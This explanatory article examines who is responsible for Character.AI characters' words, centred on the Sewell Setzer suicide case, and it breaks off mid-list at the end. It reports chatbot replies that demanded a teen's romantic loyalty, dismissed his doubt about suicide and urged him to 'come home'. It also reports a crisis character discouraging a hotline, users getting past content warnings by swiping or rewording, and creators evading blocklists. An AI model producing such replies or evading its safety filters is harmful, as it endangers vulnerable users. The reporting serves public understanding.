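# Who is responsible for what a Character.AI character says: user-written personas, romantic roleplay and the company's model

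## How a Character.AI character is made and who supplies each part

Character.AI is an online service where people chat with artificial characters, such as film heroines, historical figures, tutors and invented boyfriends. Users write most of the characters by filling in a form. The company runs a language model that generates the characters' replies.

That arrangement is at the centre of a dispute about responsibility. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of chats on the service. She blames the company's model and the product around it. Other families and several state attorneys general have made similar accusations, while the company has pointed to what its users write. Knowing who supplies which words, and who can change them, helps in judging between these positions.

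### The company and its model

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. Both came from Google, where they had worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts allegations that they wanted to release LaMDA to the public and that Google refused on grounds of safety and fairness. The order is an early ruling in Garcia's lawsuit, at a stage when a judge takes the plaintiff's account as true without testing it. Character.AI opened as a public beta in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT.

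ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* (2023), a write-up of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, reports over 200 million user-written characters. Character.AI's traffic rose from about 300 generated messages a second to more than 30,000 in roughly 18 months. In August 2024 Google rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology, in a deal that Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) puts at $2.7 billion. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

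A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, engineers set by training it on a great deal of text. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probability of a particular reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the weights and on all the text before that token.

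The context is the text the model reads before it starts a reply. The model keeps no record of the chat between replies, so the company's servers have to fetch the whole history for every new message. According to ZenML, a bug at Character.AI once hid part of that history from the model. Engineers rewrote part of the serving software and accidentally left users' messages out of an index of stored computations. In later turns, the model was in effect reading the character's messages without the user's messages between them. Its replies were still coherent enough to pass the automated tests, and the engineers took three months to find the fault, which they fixed with three lines of code.

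The company controls the model's weights and decides, through its software, what goes into the context. Users write much of that context.

Character.AI has run several models. Until the 2024 deal it trained its own from scratch, so Setzer was chatting with one of the company's own models. By the third quarter of 2025 it ran a mixture. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists about a third of the company's models as its own. Another 52% were commercial models that had already been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of text), and 15% were models fine-tuned by members of open communities. The company gave these figures to the regulator, which did not test them.

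### Filling in the form

The company's guide for creators, the *Character Book*, describes two ways to make a character. Quick mode takes less than a minute, and advanced mode offers more tools, including the definition. Garcia's complaint quotes the guide's pages on the separate fields. To illustrate these fields, suppose a user with the handle marrowfan wants to make Beatrix Loam, a short-tempered gardener who answers questions about vegetables.

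The name can affect the replies by itself, especially when the creator fills in little else or picks a famous one. Typing "Albert Einstein" is enough to get a physicist, but a model's training text contains little about a Beatrix Loam, so marrowfan has to describe her temper. The tagline is a single line that gives other users a better idea of the character ("Forty years on the same allotment"), and the short description allows 500 characters for more detail. The creator also chooses a picture and a voice.

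The greeting is the opening message of a new chat. Marrowfan might write, "Mind the seedlings. What have you killed this time?" If the creator leaves the field blank, the user has to send the first message. The site shows the creator's username beside the greeting because, in the company's words, "the system did not generate this text".

The definition is the longest field and, the company writes in its guide, "the most complicated to understand". It can hold any text, but creators most often use it for sample dialogue, writing each line as a name, a colon and a message. Marrowfan could write four or five exchanges in which a visitor asks about blight and Beatrix scolds him before she helps. In 2026 the company began testing another tool, Lorebook, which lets creators attach locations and backstories to a character, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

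Last, the creator chooses who can use the character. DeleteMe's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* explains that anyone can find and chat with a public character, only people with the link can open an unlisted one, and only the creator can use a private one. The company tells users that creators "can never see the conversations", and according to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* a creator sees only how many people have chatted with the character. If Beatrix turned cruel in someone's chat, marrowfan would find out only if that person got in touch.

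Garcia's complaint and the court's order both distinguish custom characters such as Beatrix from default characters, which the company provides. The number of default characters is hard to establish. The company states in the *Character Book* that every character on its home page was made with its creation tools, but it doesn't specify who used them. According to ZenML's version of the engineer's account, characters are essentially prompts, meaning text that a shared model reads. If that is right, a default character differs from a custom one mainly in who filled in the fields. The complaint calls the default characters "pre-trained", which might suggest instead that each has its own network.

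The user can also contribute by writing a user persona, an identity they adopt in the chat, with whatever details and preferences they want to add. If an accountant in her forties enters the persona "Sam, 19, first allotment, terrified of slugs", Beatrix's replies can address her as Sam and mention slugs. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida notes, in summarising Garcia's allegations, that it is uncertain how strongly a persona shapes the replies.

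In its guide, the company lists four influences on a character's reply: the character's fields, training from conversations (star ratings, for example), the user persona and the current conversation. It also cautions creators about the current conversation, because a character carefully built to play a word game may still follow a user who changes the subject.

### One reply from start to finish

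Sam has been chatting with Beatrix for an hour and types, "My beans have gone yellow."

Company software screens the message. For July to September 2025 the company told eSafety that it checked users' messages for child sexual abuse, self-harm and sexual content. It used classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, and on the adult service it also used lists of banned keywords. A message that matches a list of terms about suicide or self-harm brings up a pointer to support. The company's own Kaiju models can also carry an optional built-in classifier that rates the safety of what comes in, as Blockchain.News reports. Yellow beans pass. (The answers cover 2025, and do not establish what the company screened while Setzer was using the service.)

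Software also has to assemble the context. Groeneveld writes in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of a Character.AI engineering post on prompt design, that the context can include the characters involved, various attributes of the user, pinned memories, the user persona, the entire chat history and any experiments the company is running. A template fixes the order. In one of Groeneveld's samples, the context opens with an instruction that gives the character's name and tells it to be helpful and never harmful to humans. The chat so far follows, with each message preceded by its author's name and a colon, and then the user's new message. The final line contains only the character's name and a colon. The sample is a demonstration of a software tool, so the instructions for real characters may have been quite different.

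Beatrix's context would hold the company's instruction, marrowfan's description and definition, Sam's persona, the greeting, and an hour of messages, half from Sam and half from the model. The message about the yellow beans would come next, followed by the unfinished line with Beatrix's name.

The unfinished line is much of the reason the model replies as Beatrix Loam. The model continues text, and the most natural continuation is whatever the character would write next. Marrowfan's sample dialogue has the same format of name, colon and message, so in the context it resembles an earlier part of the same chat. This is probably why the company recommends that format to creators.

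Long chats can exceed the maximum length of a context. In June 2024 the company said that each new message had an average of 180 earlier messages behind it. Groeneveld explains that the software cuts the oldest messages first when the text is too long. The engineers gave character definitions a priority that protects them from being cut, so Beatrix keeps the temper her definition gives her even after the start of the chat is gone. Other information can be kept as retained memories, which users choose for a character always to remember, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families.

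The model then generates the text that follows "Beatrix Loam" and the colon. The definition and the preceding hour of scolding make tokens that begin a scolding more likely than tokens that begin a sonnet. According to ZenML, the first words appear after about 5 seconds and the median reply takes about 12.5 seconds to finish. Suppose the reply is, "Overwatered, I'll bet. Stick a finger in the soil and tell me what you feel." The model wrote that, not marrowfan or Sam, using weights the company controls and text supplied by the creator, the user and the company.

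The reply also has to pass a filter before it reaches Sam. The company told eSafety that it ran classifiers on the output of all its text, image and video models, checking for the same categories of harm. When a classifier blocks something, the user sees a pop-up warning them to comply with the terms of service, even though the model wrote the blocked text. Users under 18 had a separate model with stricter filters and a narrower choice of characters, until the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors.

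### Regenerating and editing a reply

If Sam doesn't like a reply, she can swipe to have the model write another from the same context. The new version will usually differ because the software draws tokens partly by chance. In March 2026, the company began to cap the number of swipes a day. RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit. Here Is What to Do* describes chats that took eight or nine swipes to get one usable message. Sam can also remove a message and have the character send a new one, as TechIssuesToday's *Why Character AI's edit button goes missing sometimes* recommends.

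Sam can also rewrite the reply. If she changes "Overwatered, I'll bet" to "Oh, you poor thing", the new words appear under Beatrix's name, marked "edited", and become part of the chat history that the model uses for later replies. In RoboRhythms' blog post *Why the Character AI Edit Button Fixes Everything but Solves Nothing*, one enthusiast reports editing "almost every response", but a single account doesn't show how often ordinary users edit.

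Users also slightly influence the model's weights. Their ratings slowly affect how characters respond, according to the *Character Book*, and the company told eSafety that it used both individual and collective chat histories to fine-tune its models. DeleteMe describes a setting that lets users opt out of having their new chats used for training. But the company chooses which data to train on and how, and no single user can change the model at will.

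The table sorts the parts of a chat like Sam's by author.

| Component | Who writes or makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tagline, short description, greeting, definition | The creator; the company for default characters | Whoever created the character |
| User persona and the user's own messages | The user | The user |
| Pinned memories | The user selects them | The user |
| The character's replies | The model | The user, who can regenerate, remove or edit them |
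| Company instructions and the template for the context | The company | The company |
| The model | The company, and later outside developers as well | The company; users' ratings and chats have a slow, collective effect |
| Filters on messages and replies | The company | The company |

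## Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Megan Garcia had never heard of Character.AI until the day after her son, Sewell Setzer, died, when a detective told her it was the last thing open on his phone. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that Garcia, a lawyer, reset his account password, recovered some of his chats and found a journal in his bedroom. She sued in October 2024. A judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence. Although the chats, the journal and the police report are documents, the lawsuit's explanation of why Setzer died remains an allegation.

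### From April 2023 to February 2024

Setzer started using the service on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, according to Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*. The complaint gives the date "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand. At the time, the app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over. His mother told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who wrote about the case in October 2024, that Setzer had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but had no earlier serious behavioural or mental health problems.

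Barron saw chats that no one had reported before. In the early ones, Setzer's conversation with a teacher character turned sexual, and he told a therapist character that nobody loved him. By the summer he was spending most of his time with Daenerys Targaryen, a character named after the dragon-owning princess in *Game of Thrones*. He also chatted with characters named after her relatives Rhaenyra, Viserys and Aegon. His own user personas, Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero, came from the same fictional family, so "Aegon" was a character in some chats and Setzer himself in others.

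Many of the chats with Daenerys were romantic or sexual. In others, Roose found, Setzer treated the character more like a friend, sending it dozens of updates a day about what he was doing. Garcia alleges that Setzer mentioned his age in chats and that the characters began the sexual exchanges. In Barron's account, the teacher character brought up sex in one chat, but Setzer often brought it up himself at the start of his conversations with Daenerys.

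The complaint alleges that by May or June 2023 Setzer had become withdrawn and left the school basketball team. Barron dates his first school demerit to 31 August, when he fell asleep in class after a very long session on Character.AI the day before. He got two more in September and seven in October. Late in the year he began paying for a $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for snacks. His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist advised him to spend less time on social media. The complaint alleges that neither the therapist nor his parents knew about Character.AI.

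That gap matters for the claim that the service caused his illness. His decline began soon after his first chats, which fits Garcia's account. But he might have already been becoming unwell and turned to the characters for comfort, and the dates alone don't show which happened.

Setzer wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room because he felt detached from "reality" and closer to "Dany". In an undated entry quoted in the complaint, he wrote that he could not go a day without her, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". Garcia alleges that he was too immature to understand that Daenerys was not real. Roose concluded that he did know, and pointed to the notice above every chat that characters' words are made up. The journal suggests that even if he knew she was not real, he sometimes thought of her as having feelings.

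On 23 February 2024 Setzer talked back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. That day he wrote in his journal that Dany was always on his mind and that it hurt. Garcia alleges that he tried to reach Character.AI through her Kindle and work computer. On 28 February he found the phone. According to the complaint's summary of the police report, his last act was to log in to Character.AI and tell Daenerys he was coming home. He died in hospital that evening.

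### Who created the character

Character.AI told Roose that a user had created the Daenerys character without permission from HBO or other rights holders. Neither Roose's column nor the complaint's account of the chats names the user. Garcia argues in the complaint that the company controls every character, no matter who fills in the form to create it.

Setzer may have made some of the characters himself. His parents' lawyers wrote in September 2025 that he "created characters that produced" sexually explicit exchanges and messages encouraging suicide and self-harm. Their filing is attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a written statement to a U.S. Senate subcommittee. The lawyers don't name the characters in that passage, so either Setzer or a stranger could have created Daenerys. There may also have been more than one Daenerys, since several users can choose the same name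 for their characters.

The character's definition is also missing. Neither the complaint's account of the chats nor Roose's column quotes it. It may be among the sealed exhibits, or someone may have published it elsewhere. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether the creator asked for a jealous lover or entered only a famous name and left the rest to the model.

### Loyalty and suicide

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduces one of the exchanges in its order. Setzer promised to keep living and to keep trying to get back to Daenerys, and he asked her not to hurt herself "either", which suggests that the character had just asked the same of him, though the excerpt starts too late to show it. The character promised and asked for a promise in return. Setzer offered to do anything, and the character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain "the romantic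 or sexual interests of other women".

Neither of Setzer's quoted messages mentions other women. The model introduced them, perhaps because of the definition or something earlier in the chat. Setzer was 14 and already withdrawing from other people, and the character's request came right after he had told her he would stay alive for her. Jealousy is ordinary in a romance, and an adult reader might find the line merely corny. Garcia testified that the company designed its characters to be possessive. This reply was possessive, but the exchange can't establish whether anyone at the company wanted that.

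The complaint's most serious allegations concern a conversation about suicide. Garcia alleges that after Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys character brought the subject up "over and over". She blames programming meant to make characters seem human. A simpler explanation, though it would not make the replies any safer for him, is that his earlier messages were still in the context and the model kept producing text that fitted them.

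In the same conversation, the character asked whether he had a plan. A crisis counsellor might ask this too, to judge the danger and get help. The character could not alert anyone, and Garcia testified that the service had no way of notifying an adult. Roose reports that the pop-ups directing users to a suicide prevention hotline were not active when Setzer died.

Setzer answered that he was considering something but was unsure that it would work. According to the complaint, the reply included the sentence "That's not a reason not to go through with it." Read plainly, the sentence dismisses his doubt and encourages him to go ahead. The complaint's text quotes only that sentence, and the rest of the exchange appears in a screenshot. The surrounding words matter because the sentence could have been a botched objection. Language models sometimes garble negatives, and the character opposed his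 suicide in another chat. But Setzer had only the words on the screen to go by, and a botched objection like this could be as dangerous as deliberate encouragement.

In an exchange that Roose prints, Setzer, writing as Daenero, said he sometimes thought about killing himself so that he could be free. The character objected, telling him not to talk like that. "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me", she wrote, and said she would die if she lost him. Setzer suggested that they could die together and be free together.

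The character stayed in role when it objected, offering Daenerys as his reason to live, and did not direct him to anyone outside the chat. He answered by treating the same romance as a reason to die.

A different character had responded better. In September 2023 Setzer told a therapist character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he might kill himself. Barron reports that the reply began "Please don't", described the happy times he would miss, and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Setzer wrote back that it didn't understand. Garcia told the Senate that his companion never urged him to talk to a human who could help. That may well be true of Daenerys, but the therapist character did suggest it. The company's technology could refer a user to a hotline, at least when the character was a therapist and the user was explicit about suicide.

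### The last exchange

The talk of coming home began months before Setzer died. Barron reports that in late 2023 Setzer apologised to Daenerys for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The character urged him to get there quickly and to "come home". The conversation then returned to romance.

On his last evening, Setzer told the Daenerys character that he loved her and promised to come home. The character asked him to come "as soon as possible". He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character answered, "please do my sweet king". The district court quotes these lines from Garcia's amended complaint, and the police report covers the same conversation.

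As fiction, the exchange is ordinary. A queen has been waiting for her lover, he says he is on his way, and she tells him to hurry. A model trained on stories would give that reply a high probability. The quoted lines don't mention death, and the model had no view of the room Setzer was in.

His other messages make the exchange ambiguous. He had promised to stay alive so that he could get back to Daenerys, but he had also suggested dying together as a way to be with her, so by February "home" could mean either. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* quotes Garcia as saying that her son believed he would enter the character's world by ending his life. If so, he took "please do" as an invitation to die, even though the model had produced a romantic line.

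The published accounts don't establish whether the model's input still included Setzer's earlier talk of suicide when it generated its last reply. The input would have included as much of the current chat as would fit. If he had talked about suicide earlier in that chat, those messages may have been part of the input. If he had done so in a separate chat, or long enough before that the software had cut the messages, the input may have contained only the romantic roleplay.

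The company's founders had met this difficulty before, when they led work on Meena, an earlier Google chatbot. Former Google employees, speaking anonymously, told Barron that the Meena team could get good replies to explicit talk of suicide fairly easily, but struggled when a user spoke in hints and euphemisms. Romal Thoppilan, the team's head of safety, wrote a memo on such situations and later joined the founders at Character.AI. If the employees' account is right, the founders knew years earlier that a chatbot could mishandle phrases like "come home".

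In his last minutes, Setzer also wrote his character a message that his parents' lawyers call the most significant evidence so far. The public version of their filing blacks it out. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read it but that she could not, because the company claimed his final communications as confidential "trade secrets". If the message stated plainly what he was about to do, and he sent it before the character's last reply, that reply would be hard to defend as harmless fiction. If he sent it afterwards, it would reveal more about how he had understood the reply than about what information the model had when it replied.

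### The edited messages

Some of the replies in Setzer's chats carry the label "edited", meaning that a user had rewritten them. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged this in the complaint and wrote that they could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful. They also wrote that they believed the replies in the complaint's screenshots were unedited unless they carried the label.

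When Garcia sued, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, made a stronger claim to CBS News. He said that in a number of instances the user had rewritten replies to make them explicit, and that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character". The company made a slightly weaker claim to Roose. After reviewing Setzer's account, it said that some of the more sexual and graphic replies had been edited. Roose presumed that Setzer had edited them, and added that most of the messages Setzer received were unedited.

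If Ruoti was right, Setzer wrote the most explicit sentences himself, and quoting them as the model's work would be wrong. His edits could also have affected later replies that carried no edit label, because the model would have based those replies partly on words it had not produced.

Ruoti's claim was about sexual content. He did not say that Setzer had rewritten the request for loyalty, the replies about suicide or the last exchange. The claim also doesn't explain why a service open to 13-year-olds let a 14-year-old carry on such a chat for months. Roose recreated many of the same kinds of conversations on his own account, including ones about depression and self-harm, without setting off a safety pop-up. That makes it unlikely that Setzer's edits were the main reason the characters replied as they did, although Roose was testing months later and the company may have changed the model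 by then.

Several records could narrow these disputes, and the public has not seen them in full.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The Daenerys character's definition and creator | The company; the creator | Whether a user asked for jealousy or talk of coming home, and whether that user was Setzer |
| The original text of edited replies | The company, if it kept them | Whether the edits made the replies more explicit, as Ruoti said |
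| The message from Setzer's last minutes | The company; the parents' lawyers; the court | Whether he stated his intention, and whether the model had read it before replying |
| The full context behind the last reply | The company, if it kept it | Whether the model had his earlier talk of suicide in front of it |

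## The company's case: users write the characters and steer the stories

Character.AI denied responsibility for Setzer's death, ClickOrlando (2025) reported. In court filings and statements to reporters, the company has argued that users create the characters and steer each scene by what they type and by regenerating or editing replies. It also says that it labels the result as fiction. Because users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, the company says it can't inspect each one beforehand, so it relies on blocklists, user reports and removal.

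The word "users" covers both marrowfan, who wrote Beatrix Loam, and Sam, who chats with her. If marrowfan had written a cruel character, marrowfan might be partly to blame for what followed, but Sam would not be to blame for opening the chat.

### People who build harmful characters on purpose

Some users deliberately make harmful characters. The best evidence is *Character Flaws*, which Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, published in March 2025. Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active on 31 January 2025 that presented sexualised minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or promoted hatred and violent extremism.

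To find out who was making them, the analysts collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement over six months from each of eight Reddit forums about character chatbots, then used software to group the posts by meaning. They also read archived 4chan threads and public Discord servers, and followed links from a map of X accounts that discuss eating disorders and self-harm.

The study's headline figure is more than 10,000 characters presenting sexualised minors. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where the analysts counted 7,140 in one category and about 4,000 in another. They came across just over 100 on the other four services, including Character.AI. Chub AI is mainly a library of character descriptions, which users can connect to another company's model, so the headline figure is weak evidence about Character.AI. The analysts also counted characters from their labels and descriptions, without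 chatting with them. Extremist characters were much rarer, and no service had more than 50.

Character.AI features more heavily in the findings on eating disorders. Online communities that encourage eating disorders existed long before chatbots, and when their members discussed making characters, they mostly talked about Character.AI. One Tumblr user posted detailed instructions for building an anorexia "coach". The analysts also found characters on Character.AI itself. One called Disordered Ana had over 3,000 chats, a coach had over 5,000, and a character that bullied people about their eating had over 15,000.

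Disordered Ana's greeting insulted an analyst for failing to starve. Because it was a greeting, a user may well have typed it word for word. When an analyst told another such character about a two-day fast, it cheerfully replied that it was doing the same. The character's creator had presumably asked for an encouraging companion, but a model generated that reply. Graphika says users "trained" such characters, which is misleading for Character.AI, where creators only fill in a form.

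The study supports a limited version of the company's claim. Some people want harmful characters, teach each other to make them and try to get around the rules. The study can't show what share of harmful chats begin this way, because the analysts searched for the worst examples. It also has little bearing on a character like Daenerys, whose creator may have wanted only a queen with dragons. The analysts easily got similar eating-disorder coaching from general-purpose chatbots, which supports the company's point that much depends on what users ask for, but also suggests that a model can supply harmful content without an elaborate character.

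### What steering explains

The person in the chat also has a good deal of control. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued in a brief supporting the company in Garcia's lawsuit that a chatbot's output is "explicitly dependent upon" what the user asks for (FIRE, 2025). Character.AI made a narrower version of this argument when it told reporters that Setzer had edited some of the most explicit replies in his chats.

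Users can also steer the story by regenerating replies. Someone who rejects eight replies and keeps the ninth has chosen it, though the model produced all nine. The founders wanted users to have this freedom. Garcia told the Senate that Noam Shazeer had spoken in a podcast of letting people use the technology "however they want".

A test by the news site Futurism shows that a determined user can steer a scene past Character.AI's content warnings. *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* (Dupré, late October 2024) describes chats with a character whose profile gave its age as 15 and mentioned a dream of dying with someone. A content warning blocked some of the character's replies. When Dupré asked it to use a harmless word in place of "suicide", it described a shared death in romantic terms. Another time, she tapped the refresh button after a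 warning and got an affectionate reply about dying together.

The company could fairly answer that Dupré worked to get those replies. But when it warned users about a block, it also told them they could swipe for a new response, which gave them a way past the block.

What the person chatting types doesn't explain everything Dupré found. Before she had typed anything, a character called ANGST Scaramouche, whose profile offered help to people with suicidal thoughts, put her in a scene where she was about to attempt suicide. The character's creator may have written that opening, which would fit the company's claim about who makes characters but not its claim about who steers them. In Setzer's case, too, Daenerys asked for loyalty without any visible prompt.

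### The fiction label

Every chat carried a notice that the character's words were made up. Dupré reports that in a 2023 interview with a16z, an investment firm that had backed the company, Shazeer called the characters "just entertainment" and asked, "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?"

The company was still making this argument in 2026. Pennsylvania officials sued it that May over Emilie, a character that allegedly told an investigator it held a state medical licence. The company responded that user-created characters are fictional and intended for entertainment, according to SoftwareSeni, a software vendor's blog.

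For most characters the label is accurate and probably enough. An adult who talks to a dragon-owning queen knows she is fictional, and novelists aren't expected to remind readers that a villain is invented. The label is less convincing when a character offers a real service. Dupré found one called Conforto, drawn as a boy with a puppy's nose and ears, whose profile listed skills in crisis intervention and suicide prevention. It had over 15,200 chats. When she told it that she intended to kill herself, it never suggested calling a hotline or talking to someone close to her. Another character presented as a crisis specialist argued with her when she requested a hotline, and asked why she needed other humans.

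A person in distress would see "crisis intervention" in the profile and a notice about fiction above the chat, and would have to decide which to believe. A label may also do little for someone who already knows the character is artificial. Members of the eating-disorder communities that Graphika studied were exchanging instructions for building these characters, which means many of them knew they were talking to software, and they wanted the insults because the insults affected them anyway.

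### What the company argued in court

The company's lawyers relied on a different argument when they asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case in January 2025. Their motion made three main points, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) by Clay Calvert, who writes on free speech for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. The lawyers argued that the lawsuit attacked expressive content protected by the First Amendment, that the public has a right to receive that content, and that product liability law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas.

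None of these points depends on users having written the characters. In a passage of the motion quoted in O'Shea's *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, the lawyers told the judge that she "need not wrestle" with who was speaking. The obvious law to cite for a defence based on user authorship was Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. It isn't among the three main points in Calvert's summary. One likely difficulty with this defence is that the model, not a user, wrote most of the replies.

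In the motion, the company's lawyers cited users' rights. They told the court that Garcia's demands would restrict the ability of millions of people to create and take part in conversations with characters, which is a form of the argument that users steer the stories. The company's statements quoted here about user-created characters, edited replies, fiction and the burden of moderation come from comments to the press or public interviews.

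### Games, adventure books and the fear of bland machines

The lawyers compared Character.AI to a video game. Maginative's *Character.AI Claims First Amendment Protects AI Chatbot Speech in Teen Suicide Case* quotes their argument that the First Amendment analysis is the same whether someone talks to a chatbot or meets "a video game character". Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) adds that the defendants meant non-player characters, which are game characters controlled by software.

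The comparison draws on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech. California had argued that violent games were a special problem because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that this was nothing new. Since at least 1969, children had been reading adventure books in which they choose what happens by turning to one page or another. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Calvert applies this reasoning to chatbots, arguing that their output has characters, dialogue and ideas and is still speech when the user influences it. FIRE makes two closer comparisons, to interactive fan fiction based on *Game of Thrones* and to a conversation with a performer dressed as one of its characters.

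Calvert and FIRE worry about the consequences of holding the toolmaker liable. FIRE cites a 1979 case in which a federal court in Florida refused to hold a television network responsible for violence by a boy who had supposedly become addicted to violent programmes. Judges have given similar protection to musicians, publishers and game designers, partly because a company that is liable for its most vulnerable customer's reaction will sell only the blandest work. FIRE expects AI developers to respond the same way. It also warns that if chatbot output isn't speech, a government could stop AI systems from helping activists criticise officials, or from mentioning facts the government dislikes in a student's research.

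Some of Garcia's demands support this worry. The company's lawyers objected that she wanted to stop characters from seeming like real people or telling personal anecdotes. Under that rule, Beatrix Loam could explain blight but couldn't mention her forty years on the allotment. The rule would also prevent many other harmless stories.

The comparisons are weaker when a user is in danger. The publisher of an adventure book can read every ending before a child does. The network in the 1979 case had no way of knowing how one boy was reacting. Character.AI's model writes its reply after receiving the user's message, which may be about suicide. If a 14-year-old told FIRE's costumed performer that he wanted to die, and she answered as a lovesick queen, few people would accept the costume as an excuse.

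Garcia's side also disputed that the output was speech. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a language model has no human intent and generates text by statistical methods. FIRE replied that developers choose the training text and fine-tune the model to get the output they want, so the output contains their expression as well as the user's.

That argument helps the free-speech defence but undercuts the company's statements to the press, because if the characters' replies carry the developer's expression, the company is partly their author. FIRE notes that the company had raised only its users' rights in court, which allowed it to seek protection for the replies without claiming them as its own. The game studios in *Brown* won even though they had made the games themselves. So a free-speech defence could succeed even if Character.AI had written every word,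 and its success would not show that users were the authors.

The judge was not ready to treat the output as speech at that early stage. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that the judge also refused to let the company appeal immediately. The families' cases ended in settlements (Fortune, 2026).

FIRE opposes regulating a chatbot's design even if the rules leave its words alone. It quotes a judge in a case against the game maker Activision Blizzard, who compared that idea to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. This argument works well against a ban on personal anecdotes but less well against an age check or a hotline notice outside the story, since neither requires the company to change any dialogue.

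### Moderating hundreds of thousands of new characters

In March 2025 Garcia's lawyers found several characters on Character.AI that imitated her dead son. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reports that they used his name and picture, and that one offered calls in his voice. The company removed them for breaking its rules. It told Nolan that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, and that its staff search for bad ones, respond to users' reports and keep adding to their blocklists.

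Having people review every character is impractical. If users create 200,000 characters a day and each takes one minute to review, the company would need more than 400 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day. A moderator who reads what a user wrote to define a character still won't know what the model will write in a long chat.

Creators also work around blocklists. Graphika found them misspelling the names of notorious people and using the picture to show who they meant. In eating-disorder communities, "Ed Sheeran" is a code for the disorder, and a service that blocked the name would also block fans of the singer. Enthusiasts search for characters in outside catalogues, using terms that a service's own search may block.

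So some harmful characters will get through, and finding one on the site doesn't prove that the company was careless. The cases that reporters found are harder to excuse. Setzer's name was about the most predictable one to block, since his mother, Garcia, had been suing the company for five months. The company had also been warned the previous autumn, when the BBC found characters imitating two other dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Garcia's lawyers found the copies of her son with a simple search.

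The company had banned promoting suicide since at least October 2023, yet a year later Futurism's Dupré found dozens of characters devoted to it. One of them, Scaramouche, had 1.5 million chats. She sent the company questions about her findings, but when she published, every profile she had found that invited users to discuss suicidal thoughts was still active.

She also tested the company's new hotline pop-up in 16 conversations with characters that promised support. It appeared three times, in response to only two exact phrases. After she contacted the company, more phrases triggered it, although adding one word to a blocked phrase could still prevent it from appearing. The company could evidently add phrases quickly, but it is less clear that any list of phrases would be good enough.

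A year later, the company was still removing some characters after complaints. Fortune (2025) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it and others the journalists had flagged.

The volume argument also depends on people having to read the profiles. Character.AI's business is running language models, and it could use software to read each new profile and send the doubtful ones to a moderator. The software would make mistakes, and some creators would learn to fool it, but a profile that openly advertises a dream of shared suicide is easy to interpret.

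### Writing a character and promoting it

The company runs the search tool and the home page, so it influences who comes across a public character. If it shows a harmful character to people who didn't ask for it, that is the company's own choice, no matter who wrote the definition.

The number of new characters matters much less here. Character.AI can't control how many characters its users make each day, but it can decide how many to feature, and it could feature only those that a moderator has checked. It could also have someone review the characters with the most chats first. Scaramouche would have come up for review long before it reached 1.5 million chats.

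Dupré's chat counts show that people found these characters, but not how. Some may have searched for them or followed a friend's link, and others may have seen them on a page that the company arranged. The company's records could show which. The difference matters because a user who searches for a suicide-themed character has done some of the steering that the company describes, unlike a user who sees one among the day's suggestions.

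## The opposing case: the company controls what every character says

Character.AI called the people who fill in its form "developers". Megan Garcia's lawyers thought this was the wrong word. In her complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), they argue that a creator is in much the same position as anyone who chats with a character. Both type text that influences a model, and neither can change the model itself. The core of the argument, in paragraphs 97 to 108, runs roughly like this:

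1. A creator who fills in the form only adds context for the company's model.
2. The greeting is the only text in a chat that the creator writes. The model generates everything else the character says.
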